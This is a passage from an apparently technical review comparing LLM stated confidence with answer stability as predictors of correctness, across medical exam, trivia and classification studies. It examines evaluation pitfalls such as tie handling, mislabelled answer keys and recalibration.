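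In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) measured the effect of timing by asking models for their confidence before and after answering the same questions. Kale tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. AUROC was higher after answering in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, but the median gain was only 0.04, and most gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Claude had both the largest gain, from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics, and the only drop, from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic.

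A gain of 0.04 would raise a chance-level forecast from an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, so timing alone is unlikely to explain the psychiatry result unless it mattered as much for those questions as it did for Claude on mathematics. That seems doubtful, because Kale found only small gains on factual recall, which is closer to what a board examination tests.

### Numbers that may not have been probabilities

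GPT-4o stated a confidence above 70 for all 150 questions. Models tend to state confidence in multiples of five, and only six of those lie between 71 and 100, so many right and wrong answers get the same number, and rounding can hide small differences in the model's certainty. A narrow range does not by itself lower the correlation between confidence and correctness. If a model stated 75 for every wrong answer and 85 for every right one, the correlation would be 1.

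GPT-4's confidence ratings are stranger, because most were below the 20% accuracy expected from random guessing among five options, even though GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly. It gave a confidence below 20 to 82 of the 126 questions it answered correctly and to 15 of the 24 it got wrong. On the questions it got right, its confidence averaged 30.8 with a standard deviation of 42.3, which is possible only if the ratings below 20 averaged about 4 or less.

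These replies are hard to read as probabilities. GPT-4 may have misunderstood the request, or the software may have recorded the wrong number. Hanss and colleagues accepted any response that contained a number from 1 to 100, and a sentence such as "on a scale of 1 to 100, I would say 90" contains three. A program that took the first number would record a confidence of 1. If about two thirds of the replies are unrelated to the question, they obscure most of the information in the other third and move the correlation towards zero.

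### Repeats that showed the earlier answers

From the second attempt on, the prompt included a list of the model's earlier answers to the same question. Hanss and colleagues did this to bring out inconsistency within ten attempts, and they acknowledge that it may have affected the results. The ten answers are therefore not independent samples. Their agreement measures how often the model repeats an answer when the prompt lists its earlier ones, not how often it would give that answer to the question alone.

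This could raise or lower the correlation. The list might lead the model to change its less certain answers and keep the others. Wrong answers would then become less stable than right ones, and the correlation would rise. Or the model might copy the list, so that a wrong first answer reached by chance is repeated ten times and appears as stable as one based on real knowledge. That would lower the correlation.

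GPT-3.5 seems to have re-evaluated its answers. It gave the same answer every time on only 10% of the questions it got right and on none of those it got wrong, although the sampling settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.7) favoured repetition. If a program applies temperature before top-p and only two options are plausible, it always chooses an option whose original probability is about 62% or more.

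Answers were much more stable than in the psychiatry study when similar questions were repeated independently. In *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 100 questions 50 times each in separate queries. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer more than 75% of the time on 88 of the questions. In the psychiatry study, GPT-3.5's average variance was 0.082, roughly that of a 6–4 split. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions.

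GPT-4o shows a smaller gap in the same direction. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* reports that GPT-4o gave identical answers in all five attempts on 94.6% of questions, compared with about 75% over ten attempts in psychiatry. Answers have more chances to change over ten attempts, but the list of earlier answers may also have contributed to the gap. In the gastroenterology test, stability could flag at most 5.4% of GPT-4o's answers, even if many of the stable answers were wrong.

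In psychiatry, 25% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 26% of GPT-4o's were unanimous. The bound of 1 − u/2 therefore limits the AUROC of stability to about 0.87 for both models. The published shares put GPT-4o's AUROC between 0.71 and 0.85, slightly lower than GPT-4's range. GPT-3.5 had no unanimous wrong answers, so its limit was 1, but it had the weakest correlation between stability and correctness because its right answers were unstable too.

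Independent sampling might have produced more stable errors and a lower ceiling. On the neurology questions, GPT-4 gave 18 of its 21 wrong answers in more than 75% of the queries. That threshold is looser than unanimity, so the two shares are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that the psychiatry design may have made stability look more predictive than it would in ordinary use.

### The same models asked with or after the answer

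Several other studies asked these OpenAI models for their confidence while or after they chose an answer. Schubert and colleagues used the full set of 1,956 neurology questions and asked for an answer, an explanation and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in one response. GPT-4's confidence averaged 4.93 when it was right and 4.77 when it was wrong. The difference was highly significant because the question set was so large, but it implies a correlation of only about 0.17, which would not have been significant in the psychiatry study.

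In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) had 12 models answer 655 licensing questions, each in three wordings, and divide 100 percentage points among the four options as they answered. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Across models, accuracy and confidence had a correlation of −0.40, meaning that weaker models tended to state higher confidence. This correlation does not show whether a given model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The team could have used the three wordings to test stability but did not.

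*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the psychiatry study. It tested nine models, including the same three as Hanss and colleagues, on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. The models gave a letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same response. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-4o in a test with medical images. There too, the models gave their answer and confidence in one response.

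The table puts the stated confidence from these studies on one scale. Bentegeac et al. and Han et al. reported AUROC. The other values are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations. The psychiatry study's values are given as ranges because its averages and correlations don't match.

| Study | When the model stated its confidence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
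| Hanss and colleagues | Before answering | 0.58–0.62 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.43–0.51 |
| Schubert and colleagues | After the answer and explanation | 0.55 | 0.58 | – |
| Omar and colleagues | With the answer, as shares for four options | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right after the answer | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Han and colleagues | With the answer | – | – | 0.60 |

Only GPT-4o shows a clear difference between a forecast and a confidence given with the answer. For GPT-3.5 the forecast did at least as well, and for GPT-4 the difference is small and inconsistent. The questions and wording vary as well as the timing, so even the GPT-4o difference may have other causes. Still, with an AUROC of 0.70, GPT-4o's stated confidence has some predictive value. On the licensing questions, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time when its confidence was above the best cutoff and 79% of the time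 when it was below.

Bentegeac and colleagues measured something close to stability without sampling repeatedly: the token probability of the answer letter. When the answer is a single letter, this probability is the share of samples at temperature 1 that would give that letter. It had an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-3.5, 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o, well above stated confidence for all three. The psychiatry study's ranking of the two signals therefore holds for these models on a much larger set of questions, with confidence requested after the answer and no list of earlier answers. Unlike in the psychiatry study, however, GPT-4o's stated confidence did carry some signal.

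### Low calibration error in newer models

Newer models can look much better when measured by ECE. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After a model answered, they showed it the question and its answer in a second request and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Average ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o.

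These results do not refute the psychiatry study, because Boie and colleagues measured neither stability nor discrimination. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), and a constant score would have done better on it. GPT-5 answered 91.1% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points across specialties, so labelling every GPT-5 answer "91%" would have given an average ECE of at most about 0.043. The same calculation for Claude gives at most 0.047.

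Similarly, in the psychiatry data, GPT-4o's average confidence of about 82 was close to its accuracy of 87.3%. If its confidence was unrelated to correctness, its ECE would have been between 0.05 and 0.09.

Low ECE on easy questions is also weak evidence of low ECE on hard ones. On the radiology cases of Han and colleagues, GPT-5's first answers were right 67% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.176. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 49% and 0.340. Those questions involved images and a different prompt, but much of the increase in ECE probably comes from accuracy falling further than confidence.

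### Both signals on the same medical questions

The neurology study allows a rough comparison of the two signals using independent repeats. Its stability results record only whether more than 75% of the queries gave the same answer. As a predictor of correctness, that cutoff has an AUROC of about 0.60 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for stated confidence. A finer measure might favour stability, since the cutoff treats 76% and 100% agreement alike. The stability figures also come from only 100 questions.

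Han and colleagues made a fuller comparison. They selected 94 ultrasound cases with five options each and queried every model 20 times per case, independently and at a temperature of 1. Each response included an answer and a confidence. The table gives the AUROC of four scores. "First" is the confidence in the first response, used to predict whether that response is right. "Average" is the mean confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer.

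| Model | Majority answers that were right | Stated, first | Stated, average | Stability | Stability × average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Stability was clearly the better predictor only for Gemini. For Claude, the confidence in a single response scored higher than agreement among 20 responses, and for GPT-5 the two were close. The confidence intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of each score, so most of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o's stability had a correlation of 0.590 with correctness in psychiatry but was not significantly better than guessing here, so a strong result for one model on one examination does not necessarily carry over to another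 kind of medical question.

For the score in the last column, the team multiplied the share of samples that gave each answer by their average stated confidence, then took the highest product. If 12 of 20 samples choose A with an average confidence of 80, the product for A is 0.6 × 80 = 48. When all the samples agree, the score equals their average confidence, so it can still distinguish one unanimous answer from another, which the Avg-Conf formula of Xiong and colleagues cannot do. This was the only score that did significantly better than guessing for all four models, but the team devised it after seeing the data and has not tested it on new cases.

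Answer stability can also overstate correctness. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement among samples because earlier medical research had found that such measures outperformed the alternatives. On the paper's difficult clinical problems, answers from OpenAI's o1, Gemini and two DeepSeek models agreed with each other far more often than they were correct, and smaller models were even more overconfident.

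## A trivia test where stated confidence predicted far better

In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer stability did, the opposite of the psychiatry study's result. The team put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a short answer together with its confidence, and stability was the share of three further answers that matched the first. In a separate request, each model also rated the probability that its finished answer was true, known as P(True). The results cover 99 questions because one had a disputed answer.

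| Model | Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek | P(True) | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek | Stability | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek | Average of stated confidence and stability | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Sonnet | Stated confidence | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Sonnet | P(True) | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
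| Sonnet | Stability | 0.790 | 0.144 | 0.148 |
| Sonnet | Average of stated confidence and stability | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.069 |

Stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer stability did on all three measures for both models. Always forecasting a model's overall accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Sonnet. Sonnet's stability had a Brier score of 0.148, twice as bad as Sonnet's baseline.

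### Why three repeats ranked the answers poorly

With three extra answers per question, stability can take only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. DeepSeek got 90 questions right and 9 wrong, which makes 810 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. AUROC is the average score over these pairs, with one point if the right answer has the higher stability and half a point for a tie. Four of the wrong answers had a stability of 1, so they could at best tie with a right answer. This limited the total to 630 points (an AUROC of 0.778), and the actual total was about 620.

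Those ten missing points limit how many right answers could have lacked full agreement. Each such answer loses another half point against each of the four unanimous errors, or at least two points in total. At most five right answers can therefore have lacked full agreement, so at least 85 were unanimous. Pairing these with the four unanimous errors gives at least 340 ties at the top score, which account for at least 170 of the 190 points that stability lost.

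Stated confidence lost only about 36 points over all 810 pairs. Even if all those losses were among those 340 pairs, it earned at least about 89% of the points there. DeepSeek usually stated less confidence in its repeated errors than in its repeated right answers.

Sonnet's stability was further below its ceiling of 0.875 because its correct answers were less stable. A Brier score of 0.148 is possible only if at least ten of Sonnet's 91 correct answers lacked full agreement.

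Stability can predict correctness better on recall questions when its score can take more values. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) calculated stability from the probabilities of up to ten candidate answers instead of from a few samples. On questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, this score had an AUROC of 0.886 for Marin 8B, a small open model. However, Marin 8B was not trained as a chat assistant, so this test differs from the trivia test in more than the number of possible scores.

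### How the treatment of ties changes a ranking

Stated confidence is coarse too. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to classify texts such as film reviews and shopping queries. The model stated only 8 to 12 different confidence values per dataset. On one set of reviews, it gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. A developer could reject 23.6% of the answers on that set, and the rest would be 97.9% accurate, but the next available cutoff would reject 39.7%.

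The team compared signals by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are rejected. Answers with equal confidence leave gaps in the curve, and there are two common ways to fill them.

Suppose a model's repeated samples all agree on 80 of 100 questions, and 72 of those 80 answers are right. Rejecting the other 20 answers leaves an accuracy of 90%. The only stricter cutoff rejects everything, and accuracy there counts as 100% by convention. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between these two points, which credits stability with accuracies that no cutoff can achieve. Stepwise interpolation keeps the curve at 90% until every answer is rejected.

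| Signal (Qwen3-32B) | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) | 0.689 |
| Stated confidence, average of four samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) | 0.678 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) | 0.623 |

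The choice of interpolation method, which many papers do not mention, moved answer stability from first to last among four signals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, which is the right choice for a developer who has to set a real cutoff.

The AUROC scores also support the trivia result, but only indirectly, because the tasks were classification rather than recall. On the four datasets, which held between 872 and 8,604 items each, stated confidence again ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than stability across a few samples did.

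AUROC depends on how the software counts ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues write that the default is stepwise interpolation, and one source they cite for this is Muschelli's *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019). But Muschelli checked common statistical software and found that nearly all of it counts a tie as half, which amounts to linear interpolation. One Stata command counted ties as zero and returned 0.364 instead of 0.604 on the same data. Counting ties as zero would lower the AUROC of DeepSeek's stability in the trivia test from 0.765 to 0.56 or less.

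Meyer and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their measures by averaging over every possible order of tied answers. This measure is the average error rate among accepted answers as a user accepts more of them. For DeepSeek it was 0.009 with stated confidence and 0.046 with stability, and for Sonnet it was 0.009 and 0.033. The lead of stated confidence is therefore not an artefact of interpolation.

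### What eight or nine errors can settle

DeepSeek made nine errors, so each one determines a ninth of its AUROC. In four of them, every repeat gave the same wrong answer as the original. If all the repeats for just one of those four had differed from the original answer, the AUROC of stability would have risen by almost 0.06.

The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates this uncertainty from the AUROC and the sizes of the two groups. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling*, gives a simple version. With A for the AUROC, n₁ for the number of right answers and n₀ for the number of wrong ones,

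variance = A²(1 − A) / ((1 + A) × n₁) + A(1 − A)² / ((2 − A) × n₀)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The formula assumes a typical, asymmetrical shape for the ROC curve, so the result depends on whether the researcher treats right answers or errors as the group to detect. If the researcher chooses errors, n₁ is the number of errors.

| Model and signal | AUROC | Standard error, detecting right answers | Standard error, detecting errors |
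|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek, stability | 0.765 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Sonnet, stated confidence | 0.937 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Sonnet, stability | 0.790 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

If the two signals were independent, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's gap of 0.19 would run from 0.05 to 0.33 with the smaller standard errors and from −0.02 to 0.40 with the larger ones. For Sonnet's gap of 0.15, the intervals would be 0.01 to 0.29 and −0.08 to 0.37. The true intervals are probably narrower, because both signals scored the same answers and tend to rise and fall together. Stated confidence was very likely the better signal for DeepSeek, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Sonnet's result adds less evidence than a second experiment would, because both models answered the same questions.

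In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated that a medical study needs 36 to 142 cases in each group to detect a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.90. Coarse scores and weakly correlated tests require more cases. At DeepSeek's error rate, a researcher would need about 400 trivia questions to collect 36 errors and about 1,560 to collect 142. A study with more right answers than errors needs somewhat fewer errors, because the extra right answers partly make up for them.

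### Right answers that the key marks wrong

Meyer and colleagues first used a program to compare the models' answers with TriviaQA's accepted answers. They then read every answer the program had marked wrong, 14 from DeepSeek and 12 from Sonnet, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. For instance, the program had failed to match "Hazell" with "James Hazell", and TriviaQA's answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. The team also dropped a question about the origin of French fries, on which both models had been marked wrong. These changes raised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet.

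When the answer key wrongly marks a confident, correct answer as an error, the model appears overconfident. Suppose a model correctly answers "eight" with a confidence of 0.95. Its squared error is 0.0025 if the key marks the answer right and 0.9025 if the key marks it wrong. Marking it wrong also lowers the AUROC, because the answer then counts as an error with a higher confidence than almost all the other errors.

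Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out the effect on AUROC when marking errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC − ½ = (true AUROC − ½) × (p + q − 1)

where p is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and q is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. With the disputed question left out, q was 9/13 for DeepSeek before the check. If p was 1, the formula turns a true AUROC of 0.956 into 0.82 and one of 0.765 into 0.68. The order of the signals stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.13.

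Wrong marks do the most damage when a model is accurate, because it makes few real errors to outnumber the right answers marked wrong. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a version of the formula in which a random 4% of marks are wrong, which multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.92. That factor holds when right and wrong answers are equally common. With 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones, the same 4% multiplies the distance by only 0.70.

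Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older test sets and found that in most of them, faulty labels or questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. Newer sets have similar faults. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, rebuilt OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, partly because of incorrect labels.

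Unanimous answers marked wrong need particular scrutiny because the question or answer key may be at fault. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. The paper reproduces three of these, and on each the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. One question referred to a missing figure, and another had a garbled correct option. No clinician has confirmed these faults, but such questions would inflate any count of stable errors. DeepSeek's four unanimous errors in the trivia test are better established because they still counted as errors after the reading by hand.

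That reading covered only the answers marked wrong, so wrong answers the program marked right are still in the data. If DeepSeek had one such error, stated with the confidence of a typical right answer, the AUROC of its stated confidence would fall from 0.956 to about 0.91.

### When marking errors favour one signal

Marking errors can also change which signal appears to predict correctness better if they are related to one of the scores. Santilli and colleagues showed this with answer length. Some marking programs measure how many words an answer shares with the reference, which penalizes long answers. Some confidence scores also fall as answers get longer, so they agree with the marks because of length, not correctness. Under such programs, answer length was competitive with confidence scores as a predictor of correctness. When the team used another language model as the judge, length was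 the worst predictor.

The trivia test may have had this kind of bias, because Meyer and colleagues used the same text-matching rule to mark answers and to count agreement among repeats. An oddly worded right answer could fail to match both the key and the other samples, so low stability would appear to have predicted an error. Correcting the marks by hand removes this advantage for stability as a predictor. It may then put stability at a disadvantage, because the answer now counts as right but keeps its low stability. The paper describes no hand check of the matches among repeats. Missed matches could explain some of the apparent instability in Sonnet's right answers, but they cannot explain DeepSeek's unanimous errors.

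Researchers can also make a favoured signal look better through their choice of marking method. Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately picked the most favourable method for each of 14 confidence scores. One score, the probability of an answer's least likely token, ranked among the top three in 12.5% of tests under their reference marking and in 50% under the method picked to favour it.

Language models are the best automatic judges available, but even a small error rate matters. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a judge disagreed with a human on fewer than 6% of 100 answers to TriviaQA and TruthfulQA questions. If a model gets 9% of its answers wrong, a 6% judging error rate could produce nearly as many marking errors as there are wrong answers. Judges do worse on harder material. Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet compare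 100 biographical claims by DeepSeek with Wikipedia articles. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted, and the team overturned 15 of those verdicts. That left only five contradicted claims, so the AUROC of 0.884 for DeepSeek's confidence in its claims is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest calculating AUROC separately with several judges and averaging the results. The estimate's standard deviation was up to 0.04 with one judge and roughly half that with four. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying one statistical correction for a judge's known error rate to two models can reverse their order while making the result appear highly certain.

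### Asking again and averaging the signals

Meyer and colleagues tested how much the wording of the request matters by keeping each model's answers fixed and asking about them again in two ways. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which the team subtracted from 1. They compared both results with the original P(True), not with the confidence given alongside the answer.

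The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Four to nine of the 99 answers (4% to 9%) crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a system that showed users only answers above 0.8 would have shown or hidden them depending on the wording. The models made only eight or nine errors. For Sonnet, AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one prompt and to 0.909 with the other. For DeepSeek, the first prompt raised it from 0.920 to 0.944.

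Some of Sonnet's changes may be random, since the team could not set its temperature and did not report rerunning the original prompt as a control. The changes are also small compared with the disagreement Ghosh and colleagues found between answer formats.

The P(True) results show that changing the form of the request can matter more than paraphrasing. DeepSeek's average P(True) was 0.776, well below its accuracy of 0.909, although the confidence it gave with its answers was well calibrated. P(True) had a slightly higher AUROC than the confidence given with the answer for Sonnet, but a lower one for DeepSeek.

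Averaging stated confidence with stability did not reliably improve predictions of correctness. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet. The 95% intervals for the change, −0.03 to 0.09 and −0.09 to 0.06, both include zero.

Averaging confidence and stability equally can rank a wrong answer above a right one, because stability measured over three repeats changes in steps of one third. A right answer with a confidence of 0.95 and one matching repeat scores 0.64. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.60 and three matching repeats scores 0.80.

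Another option is to rank answers by the coarser score and use the finer one only to break ties. *B-CARE* (2026) did this for a seven-value score that predicted errors in classifying the stance of a text, and AUROC rose to between 0.77 and 0.79. In the trivia test, using stated confidence as the tiebreaker would raise the AUROC of DeepSeek's stability from 0.765 to at least 0.93. This might not improve on stated confidence alone, whereas Del and colleagues found larger gains from combining the two signals in reasoning models.

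## A pre-registered audit where the ranking depends on the measure

In the trivia test, stated confidence did better than stability on every measure. Ghosh and colleagues got the split result mentioned earlier, in which stated confidence had the lower ECE but stability had twice the resolution. They had pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and the criteria for passing them in advance.

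The team tested four chat models and one base model, trained only to predict text, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each answered six sets of 500 questions, giving 30 combinations of model and question set, which the paper calls cells. Three sets tested factual recall: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and SimpleQA. The other three were GSM8K word problems and two difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems. The team measured stability using ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.8. The main analysis measured stated confidence using five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the team converted to fixed probabilities.

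### The decomposition on 842 questions

Both signals were available for 842 test questions, along with a third signal that the team read from the models' internal activations. The models got 28% of these questions right. The last column of the table shows the result of giving every answer the same score of 28%.

| | Stated confidence | Stability | Always 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 groups | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0 |
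| ECE, 10 groups | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.0017 | 0.0081 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0316 | 0.0637 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.202 |

The Brier score is the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty, and the uncertainty here is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023 for both signals. So

stated confidence: 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 = 0.1724

stability: 0.0081 − 0.0637 + 0.2023 = 0.1467

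The reported scores are slightly lower, at 0.1713 and 0.1465, because each group mixes answers with different scores. Stability is 0.006 worse than stated confidence on calibration but 0.032 better on resolution, a difference about five times as large.

Taking square roots puts these numbers in percentage points. A group's accuracy typically differed from the overall 28% by about 18 points when the team grouped answers by stated confidence, and by about 25 points when they grouped them by stability. The typical gap between a group's score and its accuracy was 4 points for stated confidence and 9 for stability. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that stability was less well calibrated because ten samples give a coarse score that is often near one of the extremes.

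This result rests on 842 questions from only 10 of the 30 cells, all with small models from one family. The base model used only two of the five labels, so the team excluded its stated confidence. Leaving out cells where the labels hardly varied probably made stated confidence look better than it was. The comparison of resolutions has no confidence intervals and was not what the team had predicted. Their registered hypothesis was that stability would have the best ECE and stated confidence the worst. That hypothesis failed because the ECEs on the full test data (0.043 for stability and 0.036 for stated confidence, on partly different questions) were too close to separate. Of the other four hypotheses, one failed, one was unsupported, one was partly supported, and the team could not test the last.

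### Why a score near the average has a low ECE

In nine of the ten cells, stated confidence never went above 0.50 after the team adjusted its scale. A score that stays close to the overall accuracy, like the constant 0.6 in the ten-question example, leaves little room for a calibration gap. A score that gives some answers 0.9 is well calibrated only if 90% of those answers are right. Scores must spread out to gain resolution, but each extreme score risks a large calibration gap.

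*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a simulation with 100,000 questions whose difficulty varies evenly from certain success to certain failure. Always forecasting the average success rate gives an ECE of 0.00, an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25. A score based only on each question's difficulty, and not on the answer, gets an ECE of 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.17. The constant forecast is slightly better on ECE, even though it contains no information about individual questions.

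Merdjanovska and colleagues included random confidence scores as a baseline when they tested Qwen3-32B on classification tasks. The random scores had an average ECE of 0.223, lower than stated confidence (0.235) or stability (0.296). But their AUROC was 0.48, so they ranked answers no better than guessing.

### What recalibration repairs

Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the scores separately within each cell before comparing them. Recalibration relabels scores with the help of questions whose answers are known, as in the ten-question example. There are several common methods:

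- Temperature scaling converts each score p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and divides them by a constant.
- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with a slope and an intercept.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the original score goes up.
- Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of answers that had similar scores.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares these methods on the stated confidence of small models, one of which is also in the audit. It fits each method on half the answers and measures ECE on the other half.

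| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Temperature scaling probably does badly in the first two rows because it can lower a score of 0.95 towards 0.5 but never below it. If a model is right 20% of the time and all its scores are above 0.5, the ECE cannot fall below 0.30. Platt scaling has an intercept, so it can move the scores down to 0.2.

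Isotonic regression has a different drawback. It merges neighbouring confidence levels where accuracy does not rise with the score, which leaves a developer with fewer possible cutoffs for deciding which answers to accept. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), it reduced about 20 different confidence values to 5 on average, and to a single value in the worst cases. Platt scaling kept all the values distinct.

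None of these methods adds information about which answers are right. In one test in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), Platt scaling moved all the stated confidences into the range from 0.56 to 0.61. The ECE was excellent, at 0.021, but the AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which tests models that interpret the internals of other models, reports that recalibration gave nearly every confidence measure a low ECE, including measures that had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A low ECE after recalibration therefore reflects the fitted rule more than the model's own confidence.

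With the audit's 842 questions in up to ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated score would show a calibration error of about 0.001 to 0.002 by chance. Stated confidence had an error of 0.0017, so there was almost nothing left to correct.

### What recalibration hides

Most obviously, recalibration hides overconfidence. When the audited models gave their confidence as a number, it was usually 90 or higher, although they got many questions wrong. A user who reads the models' stated confidence directly sees these overconfident numbers, not the recalibrated scores.

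Without recalibration, the ECE ranking can reverse. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares raw stated confidence with agreement among ten samples, using 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from models with up to 70 billion parameters. Only agreement was well calibrated. The stated confidence of chat models clustered at high values whether or not the answers were right, though OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on hard questions. Recalibration is not the only difference between this study and the audit, because the models here were larger and, for multiple-choice questions, were asked about each option separately.

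Recalibrating each cell separately also gives the scores information that did not come from the model. Suppose a model answers two sets of 100 questions, always states a confidence of 95, and gets 10% right in the first set and 50% in the second. Recalibration turns 95 into 0.1 for the first set and 0.5 for the second. Across all 200 questions, the recalibrated score has an ECE of 0, a resolution of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.74, even though within each set it is the same for right and wrong answers.

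The audit shows signs of this effect. The pooled rank correlation between stated confidence and the signal from the models' activations rose from 0.086 before recalibration to 0.83 afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells, which probably also explain some of the 0.032 resolution of stated confidence.

Stability's lead is harder to explain this way, because recalibration gives both signals roughly the same information about each cell's difficulty. The difference of 0.032 should mostly reflect better separation of questions within cells. But "twice the resolution" may understate stability's advantage within cells. For example, if differences between cells contributed 0.02 to each score, stability would have 0.044 left and stated confidence 0.012.

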